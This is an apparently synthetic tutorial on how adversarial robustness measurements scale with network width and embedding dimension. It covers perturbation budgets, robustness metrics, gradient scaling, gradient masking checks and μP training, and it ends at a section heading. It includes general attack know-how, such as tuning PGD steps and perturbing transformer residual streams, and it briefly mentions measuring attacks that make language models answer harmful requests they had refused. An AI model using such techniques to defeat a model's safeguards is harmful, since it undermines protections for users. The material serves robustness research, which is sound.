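# How sensitivity to adversarial perturbations changes with network width and embedding dimension

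## What is measured, and what it means for a network to get wider

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to a neural network's input, or to the activations inside the network, that an attacker picks to change the output. A faint pattern spread over the pixels of a photograph can turn a correct label into a wrong one, and a short string of odd tokens can do the same to a language model that sorts email. Adversarial robustness is resistance to such changes. Researchers have studied it in neural networks since Szegedy and colleagues (2014) described the effect in image classifiers. Width may affect robustness. It is the number of units in a hidden layer, written n, or the number of channels in a convolutional network.

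Researchers study width mostly for practical reasons. A small team can train and attack a network with 256 units per layer dozens of times, changing something each time, but almost nobody can do that with a network 64 times wider. So researchers attack small networks and extrapolate to wider ones. The extrapolation depends on which quantity they measured and what else changed when the network got wider.

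### A perturbation worked by hand

Suppose a classifier with four inputs computes the score w·x + b, with weights w = (1, −2, 1, 2) and b = −0.2, and answers "yes" when the score is positive. For the input x = (0.5, 0.2, 0.4, 0.1), the score is 0.5, so the answer is "yes". An attacker who can change each input by at most 0.1 lowers the score most by subtracting 0.1 from every input with a positive weight and adding 0.1 to the one with a negative weight. The input becomes (0.4, 0.3, 0.3, 0.0) and the score falls to −0.1, which changes the answer to "no".

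Random changes of the same size are much less effective. Of the sixteen ways to move each of the four inputs up or down by 0.1, only the one the attacker chooses pushes this score below zero.

The limit of 0.1 is the perturbation budget, written ε, and it must be stated together with a norm, the rule for measuring the size of a change. The example used the max norm (ℓ∞), which is the largest absolute change to any one coordinate. The Euclidean norm (ℓ2) is ordinary length, and the ℓ1 norm adds up the absolute changes. A change of size ε can move a linear score by at most ε times the dual norm of the weights. The dual of ℓp is ℓq, where 1/p + 1/q = 1, so ℓ∞ and ℓ1 are dual to each other and ℓ2 is its own dual. The smallest change that brings the score of 0.5 down to zero is therefore 0.5/6 ≈ 0.083 in the max norm, 0.5/√10 ≈ 0.158 in the Euclidean norm and 0.5/2 = 0.25 in the ℓ1 norm.

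Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, argued that this arithmetic explains much of the problem. If the weights have average size m and there are d inputs, a max-norm attack shifts the score by ε·m·d (here 0.1 × 1.5 × 4 = 0.6), so the shift can grow with the number of inputs while ε stays fixed. They trained a linear model to tell handwritten 3s from 7s, with pixel values between 0 and 1. It misclassified 1.6% of clean images and 99% of images attacked with ε = 0.25.

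### Six measurements, and what each leaves out

A deep network has no single weight vector, but very close to a given input it behaves like a linear function, and the input gradient plays the role of w. The input gradient is the derivative of the loss, or of an output score, with respect to each input coordinate. Goodfellow and colleagues used it in an attack, the fast gradient sign method, which moves every coordinate by ε in the direction that raises the loss. The gradient describes only the effect of very small changes, and a network that is flat at the data point can be steep a short distance away. A loss gradient can also be tiny because the network is very confident, even if the decision boundary (the surface in input space where the label switches) is nearby.

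The local Lipschitz constant is the largest rate at which the output can change within a small region around the input. For a differentiable function, it equals the largest dual norm of the gradient anywhere in that region. If L is this constant for the loss, no perturbation within the budget ε raises the loss by more than εL. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Do Wider Neural Networks Really Help Adversarial Robustness?*, use this bound to connect gradients to robustness. Computing the true maximum over a region with thousands of dimensions is usually infeasible, so researchers estimate it from samples. CLEVER, a method described in *Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks* (2026), samples gradients near the input and applies extreme value theory to them. Wu and colleagues instead used the largest gradient norm found during the ten steps of an attack. Their sampled maximum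 can fall below the true one, so it is a lower bound on the constant.

A worse problem for comparing networks is that rescaling a classifier's scores changes its Lipschitz constant but none of its predictions, as von Berg, Fono and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Price of Robustness*. Multiplying the weights and the bias in the four-input example by ten raises the constant tenfold, but every label stays the same and the smallest successful max-norm change is still 0.083. If wider networks finish training with larger scores, the constant will rise with width even though the decision boundary has not moved.

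The size of the smallest perturbation that changes the answer does not have this defect, because it is a distance in input space. For a linear classifier, it is exactly the score divided by the dual norm of the weights. For a deep network, *DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) approximates it by treating the network as linear at the current point, taking the step that would reach the boundary of that linear classifier, and repeating until the label changes. The paper divides the length of the resulting perturbation by the length of the input and averages this ratio over a test set. The procedure is greedy and need not find the true minimum. A minimal perturbation meets the decision boundary at a right angle, and *Revisiting DeepFool* (2023) showed that DeepFool's perturbations often do not.

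The choice of attack can greatly affect the measured perturbation size. For GoogLeNet, an image classifier, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues reported an average relative perturbation of 0.0019 with DeepFool and 0.047 with the fast gradient sign method, which is about 25 times as large. Part of the gap arises because they set ε for the second method to the smallest value that fooled 90% of the images. An average distance also hides the spread, since a few examples far from the boundary can offset many that are very close to it.

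The other three measurements count examples instead of measuring distances or slopes.

Robust accuracy is the share of all examples that the network classifies correctly under every perturbation the attack tries within the budget. A weak attack misses perturbations that would have worked, so the reported figure is an upper bound on the true one. An example counts as robust only if the network classifies it correctly and no allowed perturbation changes the prediction. Wu and colleagues separate these two properties and call the share of examples with the second one perturbation stability, whether the prediction is right or wrong. Because perturbation stability ignores correctness, a useless network that gives every input the same label has a perfect score.

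*Robustness in deep learning* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2022) uses "perturbation stability" differently, for the average size of the output change that the input gradient predicts for a random perturbation in a Euclidean ball. No attacker chooses the perturbation, and a larger value means a less robust network, which is the opposite of Wu's measure. Zhu, Liu and colleagues reasonably chose an average because a Lipschitz constant describes only the worst case. From here on, the term has Wu's meaning.

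Attack success rate is the share of a model's correct responses that become wrong under attack. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe, McKenzie and colleagues, 2024) uses it for text classifiers, excluding examples the model already got wrong because a mistake on those could reflect a lack of ability. For models that write text, the paper starts from harmful requests that the model refused before the attack, and another language model judges whether the attacked model then answered. The drawback is that each model's rate is calculated on its own set of examples. A weak model may get only the easy examples right, and its answers to those may also be the hardest for an attack to change.

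These counts can give conflicting results for the same pair of models. In the invented table below, "holds" means no perturbation in the attack changes the label, and "flips" means at least one does. Natural accuracy is accuracy without any attack.

| Example | Narrow model | Wide model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | right, holds | right, holds |
| 2 | wrong, holds | right, holds |
| 3 | wrong, holds | right, flips |
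| 4 | right, flips | right, flips |
| Natural accuracy | 2 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| Robust accuracy | 1 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Perturbation stability | 3 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Attack success rate | 1 of 2 | 2 of 4 |

Robust accuracy doubles, stability falls and attack success rate stays at 50%, so whether the wide model is "more robust" depends on the measure. Most of the disagreement comes from Example 3, where the narrow model's prediction was wrong and did not change under attack, while the wide model's is right but changes easily. Wu and colleagues also found rising robust accuracy alongside falling stability in some of their real image classifiers.

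### Width, dimension, depth and parameter count

"Bigger" can refer to several numbers, and an experiment that changes two of them at once cannot assign the effect to either.

The input dimension d is the number of input coordinates the attacker can change. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 of them, and doubling the number of channels in the classifier does not change that number.

Widening a transformer, the type of network behind current language models, can also enlarge the space an attacker works in. A transformer represents each token as a vector, whose length is the embedding dimension, written d_model. Each layer reads this vector and adds to it, and the running sum is called the residual stream. *Feature-Learning Networks Are Consistent Across Widths At Realistic Scales* (Vyas, Atanasov et al., 2023) takes d_model as the width of a transformer and makes the hidden layer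 of each feedforward block four times as wide, so a wider transformer also has longer token vectors. An attacker who types text has the same choice of tokens at any width, but one who adds a vector directly to the residual stream has more coordinates to change in a wider model. A trend measured with the second kind of attack therefore combines the effects of the wider network and the larger attack space.

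Depth, the number of layers, can also affect sensitivity. Soleymani and Daneshmand (2026), in *On Lipschitz Explosion in Deep Neural Networks with Normalization*, prove that in networks with normalization layers (which rescale activations during training) the input Lipschitz constant can grow exponentially with depth. This can happen even when no layer's weight matrix stretches any vector, so layer-by-layer checks do not reveal it. This worst-case result does not show what usually happens, but it is reason enough to hold depth fixed in a study of width.

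Doubling a network's width at fixed depth roughly quadruples its parameter count, because the number of weights per layer grows with the square of the width. A hidden layer with n inputs and n outputs has n² weights. In the transformers just described, attention uses four n by n matrices and the feedforward block uses two n by 4n matrices, which makes 12n² weights per layer.

In small models, the number of weights grows noticeably more slowly than the square of the width n, because the first and last layers grow only in proportion to n. For example, a fully connected network with six weight matrices that sorts images of 3,072 pixel values into ten classes has about 1.05 million weights at width 256, 7.35 million at 1,024 and 79.7 million at 4,096. Quadratic growth would multiply the weights by 16 each time the width quadruples, but the actual factors are 7.0 and 10.8.

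A trend has a different slope when plotted against parameter count than when plotted against width. If a measurement grows as the square root of width, it grows only as the fourth root of parameter count at fixed depth, so the trend looks half as steep on logarithmic axes. If depth increases in step with width, parameter count grows roughly as the cube of width, which changes the slope again, and the data also include any effect of depth. Howe and colleagues plot attack success against parameter count for two families of language models, so their results are evidence about total size and only indirectly about width.

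### What training does to a wide network

Networks of different widths can also learn different amounts from the same training run. The cause is the parametrization, the rule that sets initial weight sizes, layer multipliers and learning rates as functions of width.

Some rule for scaling weights with width is unavoidable, because a unit that adds up n randomly weighted signals gets a sum that grows as √n. Common initialization schemes therefore shrink the starting weights as 1/√n to keep activations at a steady size. Standard parametrization does this and uses one learning rate for all layers, with no adjustment for width. This controls the size of activations only at the start of training. As *Scaling laws for amplitude surrogates* (2026) notes, the size of some weight updates then depends on n, so using the same settings at two widths does not train both networks in the same way.

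*There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) describes two kinds of training in the limit of infinite width, depending on how the final layer is scaled. If the final layer shrinks as 1/√n, each weight and internal feature barely moves during training, but there are so many weights that these tiny movements add up to a large change in the output. This is the lazy regime. The network behaves like a kernel method, predicting from a measure of similarity between inputs (the neural tangent kernel) that was fixed before training began. If the final layer shrinks as 1/n instead, the output starts near zero and the weights have to move much further to fit the data. Internal features then change by an amount that does not vanish as the network widens, which is the feature-learning regime. Maximal update parametrization, or μP, is a set of scaling rules designed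 to keep networks of every width in that regime.

Which regime a network is in depends on more than its width. Simon and colleagues repeated an experiment by Chizat and colleagues with a small network of 200 hidden units, changing only a multiplier on its output. With a multiplier of 0.1, the hidden weights grew and gathered around the directions that mattered for the task. With a multiplier of 30, the weights hardly moved, although the loss still fell.

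The difference between lazy training and feature learning matters for sensitivity because the input gradient depends on the hidden features, which stay close to their random initial values in the lazy regime. Much of the mathematics of robustness for wide networks still assumes lazy training because it is easier to analyse. *Adversarial Robustness of NTK Neural Networks* (2026) proves its results in that limit and leaves finite widths and feature learning to future work.

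Adversarial training changes the training objective so that, at each step, the network trains on the worst perturbation an attack can find. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write this as a minimum over a maximum, min over weights θ of the average over the data of [max over allowed perturbations δ of loss(θ, x + δ, y)], where y is the correct label. The inner maximum is the attack, which they approximate with projected gradient descent (PGD). PGD takes many small gradient steps on the input and returns to the allowed set whenever a step leaves it. The outer minimum is ordinary training on the attacked inputs. Wu and colleagues use a more general form, the ordinary loss plus λ times the extra loss that the attack causes. Setting λ = 1 gives Mądry's version, and λ = 0.5 gives the equal mix of clean and attacked examples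 that Goodfellow and colleagues had used. In Goodfellow and colleagues' work, the error rate on attacked digits fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. Mądry and colleagues also reported that networks need much more capacity to resist attacks than to classify clean images, which is one source of the belief that wider networks are more robust.

### What "stable across width" means

A measurement can be stable across width in two senses, neither of which has anything to do with perturbation stability.

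The simpler one uses a scaling exponent, which is the α in M ∝ n^α, where M is the measurement and n is the width. Measurements at two widths are enough for a first estimate: α = log(M₂/M₁) / log(n₂/n₁). Suppose the average gradient norm is 2.0 at width 256 and 2.1 at width 1,024. Then α is about 0.035, which is no change for most purposes. If the norm had risen to 4.0 instead, α would be 0.5, and increasing the width by a further factor of 64 would multiply the norm by eight.

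The other sense is convergence to a limit. Vyas and colleagues call a property consistent if, beyond some width, its values all lie within a small interval with high probability. In practice they check that the differences between successive widths shrink and that narrower networks approach the widest one. For example, the values 5, 4, 3.5 and 3.25 at widths 128, 256, 512 and 1,024 are still falling, but each drop is half the one before, so they are approaching 3. A power law through the first two points would predict 2.56 at width 1,024 and would keep falling towards zero. Shares such as robust accuracy cannot exceed 100%, so no rising power law can describe them at every width, and convergence is the more natural thing to look for.

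Vyas and colleagues found this kind of consistency in networks trained with μP, for loss curves, individual predictions and internal representations. The width needed for this depended on the task. It was about 128 channels for an easy set of small images, about 512 for ImageNet (a much harder set of photographs) and around 4,000 for a transformer trained on Wikipedia text. On the harder tasks, narrow networks fell behind as training went on, and repeated passes over the same data widened the gaps between widths. They did not test the networks against an attacker. Two networks can agree closely on ordinary inputs and still differ on the unusual ones an attacker looks for, so consistent loss does not guarantee consistent robust accuracy.

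Two training methods can keep the same ranking as a network gets wider even if their robust accuracies and the gap between them change. Suppose method A gives 40% robust accuracy in a narrow network and method B gives 45%, while in a wide network they give 55% and 56%. B is better at both widths, so the narrow network's results correctly identify the better method. They don't predict the accuracies in the wide network, or that the gap would shrink from five points to one.

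## Choosing the perturbation and its size as dimension grows

To compare a narrow network with a wide one, a researcher has to decide how large a perturbation to allow in each. If both networks take the same images as input, the same limit works for both. The choice is harder when the attacker perturbs a vector that has more entries in the wider network, such as a transformer's token vectors. The same nominal limit can then be much stricter at one width than at the other, and measuring it in different units can reverse the trend in sensitivity as width grows.

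### The first-order rule

For a small perturbation δ, the loss at x + δ is about loss(x) + g·δ, where g is the gradient of the loss at the input x. The attacker wants the allowed δ that makes g·δ largest. If the max norm of δ is limited to ε, that δ is the fast gradient sign step, which raises the loss by about ε times the ℓ1 norm of g. If the Euclidean norm is limited to ε, the best δ points along g and raises the loss by about ε times the Euclidean norm of g. If the ℓ1 norm is limited to ε, the best δ changes only the coordinate where the gradient is largest in magnitude.

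In general, an attack with an ℓp budget of ε raises the loss by about ε times the dual norm of the gradient (Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues, 2019, *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*). This is the rule for linear classifiers, with the gradient in place of the weights.

To see how far the approximation holds, they trained convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, with several kinds of adversarial training and gradient penalties. The average gradient norm almost determined the share of images whose label an attack could change, whichever training method they used. DeepFool, one-step attacks and iterative attacks gave different shares, but the shares varied with the gradient norm in much the same way for all of them. The approximation underestimated the effect of the attacks, however. In networks trained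 on images enlarged to 256 pixels per side, the gradient at the original image was on average only half as large as the gradient around it.

### Why max-norm and Euclidean budgets scale differently

Suppose an attack moves every coordinate of a d-dimensional input by 0.01. The max norm of this perturbation is 0.01 for any d, but its Euclidean length is 0.01√d, which is 0.55 for a 32 by 32 colour image and 4.43 for a 256 by 256 one. If the Euclidean budget stays at 0.55 for the larger image, an attack that changes every coordinate equally can move each one only an eighth as far. To avoid this, Simon-Gabriel and colleagues set the ℓp budget to ε∞ · d^(1/p), where ε∞ is the change allowed per coordinate, so the Euclidean budget grows as √d.

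The choice of norm alone can change the scaling exponent for the same networks. If the coordinates of the gradient have typical size s, its ℓ1 norm is about ds and its Euclidean norm is about √d · s. When s shrinks as 1/√d, the damage from a fixed max-norm budget grows as √d, while the damage from a fixed Euclidean budget does not grow.

Dirksen, Finke and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal estimates for the ℓ^p-Lipschitz constants of deep random ReLU neural networks*, prove that the gap also holds for the largest slope anywhere in the input space. In wide random networks without bias terms, the Lipschitz constant grows as √d for Euclidean perturbations and as d for max-norm ones. Both exponents are 1/2 higher than in the calculation above because the first-layer weights are initialized at a size that does not shrink with d, but the ratio is still √d. Neither growth rate depends on the width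 of the hidden layers, provided the width is large enough relative to d and the depth. With bias terms, the upper bound can include a factor equal to the square root of the logarithm of the width.

### How gradients grow with input dimension

Goodfellow and colleagues estimated that the damage from a max-norm attack grows in proportion to the input dimension d, assuming that the typical weight stays the same size as d grows. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues corrected this estimate by accounting for common initialization, which shrinks the weights of a unit with d inputs as 1/√d. A max-norm attack of size ε on a single unit then changes its output by about ε × d × 1/√d, or ε√d.

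In deep networks, the ℓ1 norm of the gradient also grows as √d, because the hidden widths cancel. Take a network with d inputs, hidden layers of n₁ and n₂ units, and one output. The derivative of the output with respect to one input is a sum over all n₁n₂ paths from that input to the output, and each path contributes the product of its weights. The weights along a path have variances proportional to 1/d, 1/n₁ and 1/n₂, so each path contributes a variance of about 1/(d·n₁·n₂). Multiplying by the number of paths leaves 1/d. Each gradient coordinate therefore has a typical size of 1/√d, and summing the absolute values of all d coordinates gives an ℓ1 norm proportional to √d.

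The theorem covers fully connected and convolutional networks at initialization with ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs. It does not cover residual connections, which transformers use. Average pooling, which replaces a block of values with its mean, makes the gradients smaller, and a different parametrization can also change their size.

Training could have removed the dependence on d, so the same researchers also tested trained networks. They enlarged CIFAR-10 images from 32 pixels per side to 64, 128 and 256 by copying adjacent pixels, and trained separate networks at each size. Every network had eight convolutional layers of 64 channels and the same number of parameters. The input dimension grew 64-fold, from 3,072 to 196,608, while the width stayed fixed. On test images, the ℓ1 gradient norm grew in proportion to √d, or about eightfold over the whole range. A max-norm attack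 of 0.08% of the pixel range changed more predicted labels at the larger sizes, although accuracy on unperturbed images was the same at all four.

Adversarial training flattened this trend, and enough of it removed the dependence on d, at about the point where natural accuracy began to fall. Copied pixels add no information, so a network could undo the enlargement by averaging each block, and adversarial training had roughly that effect. The researchers then repeated the test with about 80,000 real photographs of 256 pixels per side, which they shrank to get the smaller sizes. Vulnerability again rose with d. But after adversarial training, networks given full-size photographs combined accuracy and robustness better than those given shrunken ones, so extra input dimensions need not be harmful.

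The choice of images on which gradients are measured also matters. On the training images, gradient norms fell during training and became the same at every image size, even without adversarial training. The √d growth appeared only on held-out images, so a study that measures gradients on its training data could miss it.

Galloway, Golubeva and colleagues (2019), in *Batch Normalization is a Cause of Adversarial Vulnerability*, traced the growth after training to batch normalization, which rescales each unit's activations by the mean and spread of the current batch. The networks in these tests used batch normalization, and when they replaced it with weight decay, a penalty on large weights, the link between vulnerability and input dimension disappeared. Batch normalization also lowered accuracy under attack at a fixed image size. On CIFAR-10, a small VGG-type network kept 52.9% accuracy under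 a PGD attack without it and 35.7% with it. The √d growth is therefore proven at initialization, but it is only one possible outcome of training.

### The same experiment in two units

Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, trained 192 networks on three image sets, at sizes from 64 to 400 pixels per side. For each network, they measured the mean squared change per pixel value needed to fool it on 90% of the images it had classified correctly. As image size increased, the change needed to fool the most robust network at each size fell about sixfold on photographs of food and more than twentyfold on the harder task of identifying which AI image generator had made a picture. They conclude that adversarial examples get easier to construct as dimension increases.

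That conclusion holds for change per pixel. The table below shows their results for one network, an adversarially trained ResNet-50 on the food photographs, with the mean squared change converted into two other units. Pixel values run from 0 to 1.

| Pixels per side | Input dimension | Mean squared change | Typical change per coordinate | Euclidean length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 12,288 | 0.000316 | 0.0178 | 1.97 |
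| 128 | 49,152 | 0.000149 | 0.0122 | 2.71 |
| 256 | 196,608 | 0.0000865 | 0.0093 | 4.12 |
| 400 | 480,000 | 0.0000568 | 0.0075 | 5.22 |

From the smallest images to the largest, the change needed per coordinate falls by a factor of 2.4, while the Euclidean length needed rises by a factor of 2.6. Both columns are correct, but for images the change per coordinate is closer to what a viewer would notice, because an image with more pixels is a longer vector.

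These results also show that trained networks follow the √d rule only loosely. If gradients grew exactly as √d and all else stayed the same, the change needed per coordinate would fall 6.25-fold between 64 and 400 pixels. For ResNet-50 without any defence, it fell 2.8-fold on the food photographs and 11.5-fold on the generator task. Larger images also show finer detail, which the networks may learn to rely on, so these comparisons do not isolate the effect of dimension.

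### Random directions are a poor substitute for attacks

The gap between a random perturbation and the worst one of the same length widens with dimension. If δ has length ε and a random direction, its dot product with the gradient g is a sum of d small terms with random signs, which mostly cancel. The typical size of g·δ is ε‖g‖/√d, where ‖g‖ is the Euclidean length of g, while the worst direction gives ε‖g‖. At first order, the worst direction is therefore √d times as effective, which is about 22.6 times for d = 512 and 64 times for d = 4,096.

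*Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015) proves this gap for linear classifiers. *Robustness of classifiers* (Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard, 2016) extends the result to networks whose decision boundary is nearly flat around the input. It also considers an attacker who can pick the worst direction only within a random subspace of m dimensions. This attacker needs a perturbation √(d/m) times as long as an unrestricted attacker does, which is only ten times as long when m is 1% of d. In tests on four image classifiers, with m between d/4 and d/100, the average length needed was within 10% of this prediction. The tests did not include a single random direction (m = 1), the case where the theory requires the flattest boundary.

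This makes noise tests on small models a poor way to predict how attacks will affect large ones. Suppose random noise of length 1 does equal damage to a model with 512 dimensions and a model with 4,096. Then ‖g‖/√d is the same in both, so ‖g‖ is 2.8 times as large in the bigger model. An attack of length 1 therefore does 2.8 times as much damage to the bigger model, a difference the noise test doesn't detect.

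Trying many random directions and keeping the worst does not solve the problem. In 512 dimensions, about one in 85 random directions has at least a tenth of the effect of the worst possible direction, but in 4,096 dimensions, fewer than one in ten billion do.

Testing with random noise can also give the wrong ranking of networks' adversarial robustness when the dimension is fixed. Galloway and colleagues compared the top-5 accuracy of two pretrained VGG-16 ImageNet classifiers, one with batch normalization and one without. The one with batch normalization was more accurate under random noise (65.4% versus 60.7%) but less accurate under a PGD attack (22.0% versus 32.8%).

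### Budgets for internal activations

Some attackers add δ to a hidden vector h, such as one token's vector in the residual stream. If the entries of h keep a typical size of 1 as the model gets wider, the Euclidean length of h is √d_model, which is 22.6 at 512 dimensions and 64 at 4,096. A perturbation of length 2.26 is then 10% of the length of h in the narrower model but only 3.5% in the wider one. The wider model may therefore look more robust simply because the attack on it was weaker relative to h.

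An absolute budget like this fixes the length of δ. A per-coordinate budget fixes the typical change to each entry, and a relative budget, ρ, fixes the length of δ as a fraction of the length of h. The next table shows the length of δ each budget allows at 4,096 dimensions when they all allow the same length at 512.

| Budget | Length allowed if entries of h stay at size 1 | Length allowed if entries of h grow to size 2 | Question it answers |
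|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute, length 2.26 | 2.26 | 2.26 | Does the model withstand a change of a known total length? |
| Per coordinate, 0.1 | 6.4 | 6.4 | Does it withstand an error of known size in every entry, such as rounding? |
| Relative, ρ = 0.1 | 6.4 | 12.8 | Does it withstand a change that is a known share of the signal? |

The relative budget is usually the best default for comparing widths. Many transformers normalize each token vector before passing it to a layer, so multiplying both h and δ by ten doesn't change the layer's input, and only their relative size matters. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues make a similar argument for images. The average squared pixel value hardly depends on resolution, so the Euclidean length of an image grows as √d, and a Euclidean budget that also grows as √d keeps the ratio of signal to perturbation constant.

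The choice between an absolute and a relative budget changes the exponent here, as it does for images. If the Euclidean length of the gradient does not change with width, the damage is constant under an absolute budget. Under a relative budget, it grows as √d_model, provided the entries of h stay the same size. This depends on the parametrization, so measuring the length of h at every width is safer than assuming it.

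Recording the smallest successful perturbation for each example, along with the length of h, also helps because anyone can then convert Euclidean results from one budget to another. Robust accuracy at a single ε does not allow this, since it doesn't show what would have happened at 2.8 times that ε. Attacks that put no limit on the length of δ avoid the choice of budget, but they measure how much of the output an attacker can control rather than how small a change is enough.

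### Checking that the attack is equally strong at every width

Even with the right budget, measured robustness can rise with width when true robustness does not, if the attack misses more adversarial perturbations on wider networks. Suppose two networks each classify 90% of images correctly, and each would still classify 40% correctly under a perfect attack. An attack tuned on the narrow network succeeds on 98% of that network's vulnerable images, which gives a robust accuracy of 41%. The same attack succeeds on only 80% of the wide network's vulnerable images, which gives 50%, so the wide network appears nine points more robust although the two are equally robust.

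A fixed step size could cause this. With ρ = 0.1, an attack on activations that takes ten steps of length 0.3 can travel at most 3.0. That exceeds the budget of 2.26 at 512 dimensions but is less than half the budget of 6.4 at 4,096, so the attack on the wider model never reaches the edge of its budget. Setting the step size as a fraction of the budget removes this error.

The number of attack steps also needs checking at each width, usually by increasing it until robust accuracy stops falling. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, used between 100 and 10,000 steps, depending on how many each attack needed to converge. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues allowed up to 5,000 and also adjusted the step size during evaluation. It also helps to run the attack from several random points within the budget and count an example as robust only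 if every run fails.

Taking more steps does not help an attack when the network has gradient masking, meaning that adversarial examples exist nearby but following the gradient does not lead to them. Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from a 2018 machine-learning conference and found that seven relied on gradient masking. Their new attacks broke six of the seven completely and one partly. Masking can also arise by accident, for example from numerical errors or gradients that become too small to use. If wider networks are more confident, their loss gradients may shrink in this way.

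The same paper lists five signs of masking:

- One-step attacks work better than attacks with many steps.
- Attacks made without access to the network's gradients work better than attacks that use them.
- An attack with an unlimited budget does not succeed on every example.
- Random sampling within the budget finds adversarial examples that the gradient attack missed.
- A larger budget does not raise the success rate.

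*Modeling Adversarial Noise for Adversarial Training* (2021) reports results that show no sign of gradient masking. Accuracy was 76.81% against one PGD step and 44.83% against 40 steps. It fell to 26.59%, 14.66% and 8.12% as the budget doubled three times, and to zero with a very large budget. For images that had survived PGD, a search of 100,000 random points within the budget found no adversarial examples. Perturbations made on a different network were weaker than direct ones, leaving accuracy at 70.13%. This transfer test is easy to run on a series of image classifiers of different widths, because perturbations made on the narrow network can be tried on the wide one. If they work better than a direct attack on the wide network, its gradients are probably masked.

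*Gradient Masking and the Underestimated Robustness Threats of Differential Privacy* (2021) adds a comparison with gradient-free attacks, which use only the network's outputs and should do worse than gradient-based ones. If such an attack estimates the gradient by changing one coordinate at a time, it needs 513 evaluations of the network in 512 dimensions and 4,097 in 4,096, so with a fixed number of evaluations it is weaker on the larger vector. In language models, the amount of computation also matters, since each evaluation of a larger model requires more.

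A network can pass all five checks and still have masked gradients. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) gives a counterexample using defences that inject random noise into the network. The checks can also miss smaller weaknesses in an attack. In the clean result above, AutoAttack, a standard combination of several attacks, lowered accuracy to 39.43%, 5.4 points below the accuracy under 40 steps of PGD. A gap that large could easily account for a reported gain from width.

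*Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) argues for measuring the extent of masking, so that researchers can compare networks instead of only passing or failing each one. A simple way to do this across a series of widths is to run two quite different attacks on every network and plot the difference between their results against width. If the difference is constant, both attacks give trends with much the same slope. If it grows with width, at least one attack is losing strength, and its trend cannot be trusted.

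## Training a series of widths that can be compared

A width sweep is a series of models that differ in width and as little else as possible. If the wide networks are trained less well than the narrow ones, even a perfect attack gives a misleading trend. This can happen if you change only the width n in a working training script, because the learning rate stays the same and may not suit every width.

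In *Tensor Programs V*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2022) trained small fully connected networks of different widths on CIFAR-10. They used standard parametrization and stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which moves each weight in proportion to its gradient. The best learning rate shifted by roughly a factor of ten between widths of 256 and 8,192. The best rate for the narrowest network gave very poor results on the widest one, or made its training diverge. Anyone who attacked these two networks after training both at that rate would be comparing a well-trained network with a badly trained one, and could not tell how much of the difference came from width.

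### Why one learning rate does not suit every width

The cause can be seen in a linear network with one input x, n hidden units and one output. Its output is (V·U)x, where U holds the n input weights and V the n output weights. Standard parametrization initializes the entries of U at a typical size of 1 and those of V at 1/√n. The n terms summed in V·U have random signs and mostly cancel, so V·U starts at a typical size of 1 at any width.

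One step of SGD with a learning rate of 1 adds θU to V and θV to U, where the size of θ depends on the example and the loss but not on n. The new product contains the term θU·U. U·U is a sum of n squares, which can't cancel, so the term is about θn. If θ is 0.01, the term is about 2.6 at width 256 and 82 at width 8,192.

Dividing the learning rate by n would stop this growth, but it would also nearly stop the input weights from learning. Their update contributes the term θV·V, which is about θ at any width, and the lower rate would shrink it to about θ/n. Yang and colleagues found the same imbalance in transformers. After one step of training, the output scores (logits) and the attention scores had changed more in wider models, while the word embeddings had changed by the same amount at every width. A learning rate low enough to control the scores therefore leaves a wide model's embeddings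 almost untrained. At width 8,192, a transformer with standard parametrization and a tuned learning rate still did worse than a μP transformer.

Standard parametrization with a learning rate proportional to 1/n, where n is the width, has a stable infinite-width limit, but that limit is in the lazy regime. As width increases in such a sweep, training moves gradually from feature learning towards the lazy regime, so a change in sensitivity might come from the change of regime.

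### μP layer by layer

μP gives each kind of layer its own scaling rule. In the table, ∝ means "in proportion to", and the numbers of inputs and outputs stay fixed as the width n grows. Adam is an optimizer that is common in language-model training.

| Layer | Initial variance | Multiplier | SGD learning rate | Adam learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input weights and all biases | constant | 1 | ∝ n | constant |
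| Hidden weights | ∝ 1/n | 1 | constant | ∝ 1/n |
| Output weights | constant | ∝ 1/n | ∝ n | constant |

The multiplier is a fixed number that scales the layer's output. Standard parametrization has no multipliers, initializes the output weights with variance 1/n, and uses the same learning rates at every width.

Another version of μP trains identical networks without the output multiplier. It initializes the output weights with variance 1/n² and makes their learning rate proportional to 1/n for both optimizers. In the linear example, this makes both update terms approximately θ at every width. Combining the variance from one version with the multiplier from the other produces a network that matches neither.

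The Adam column has a 1/n because Adam divides each gradient entry by its recent typical size, so every weight moves by about the learning rate at each step. A hidden unit adds up n weighted inputs, and the changes to its n weights mostly push the sum in the same direction. With a learning rate of 0.001 and inputs of size 1, one step can change the sum by 0.256 at width 256 and by 4.1 at width 4,096. μP divides the learning rate by 16 at the larger width, which makes the change 0.256 in both networks.

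In a transformer, the attention and feedforward matrices count as hidden weights, the token embeddings as input weights, and the final layer that produces the logits as output weights. μP also changes the scaling of attention scores, which are dot products of query and key vectors. Transformers usually divide these scores by √d, where d here is the head size, the number of entries in each vector. This suits the start of training, when queries and keys are unrelated. Training makes them correlated, so their dot product grows in proportion to d, and μP divides by d instead.

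These rules fix how the settings change with width, but not their values at any one width. Researchers usually pick a base width at which the μP network is identical to an ordinary one, and scale the settings relative to it. With a base width of 256, a network of width 1,024 uses a quarter of the tuned Adam learning rate in its hidden layers and an output multiplier of a quarter. Identifying the parametrization therefore requires comparing networks of different widths.

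### Checking that activations stay level

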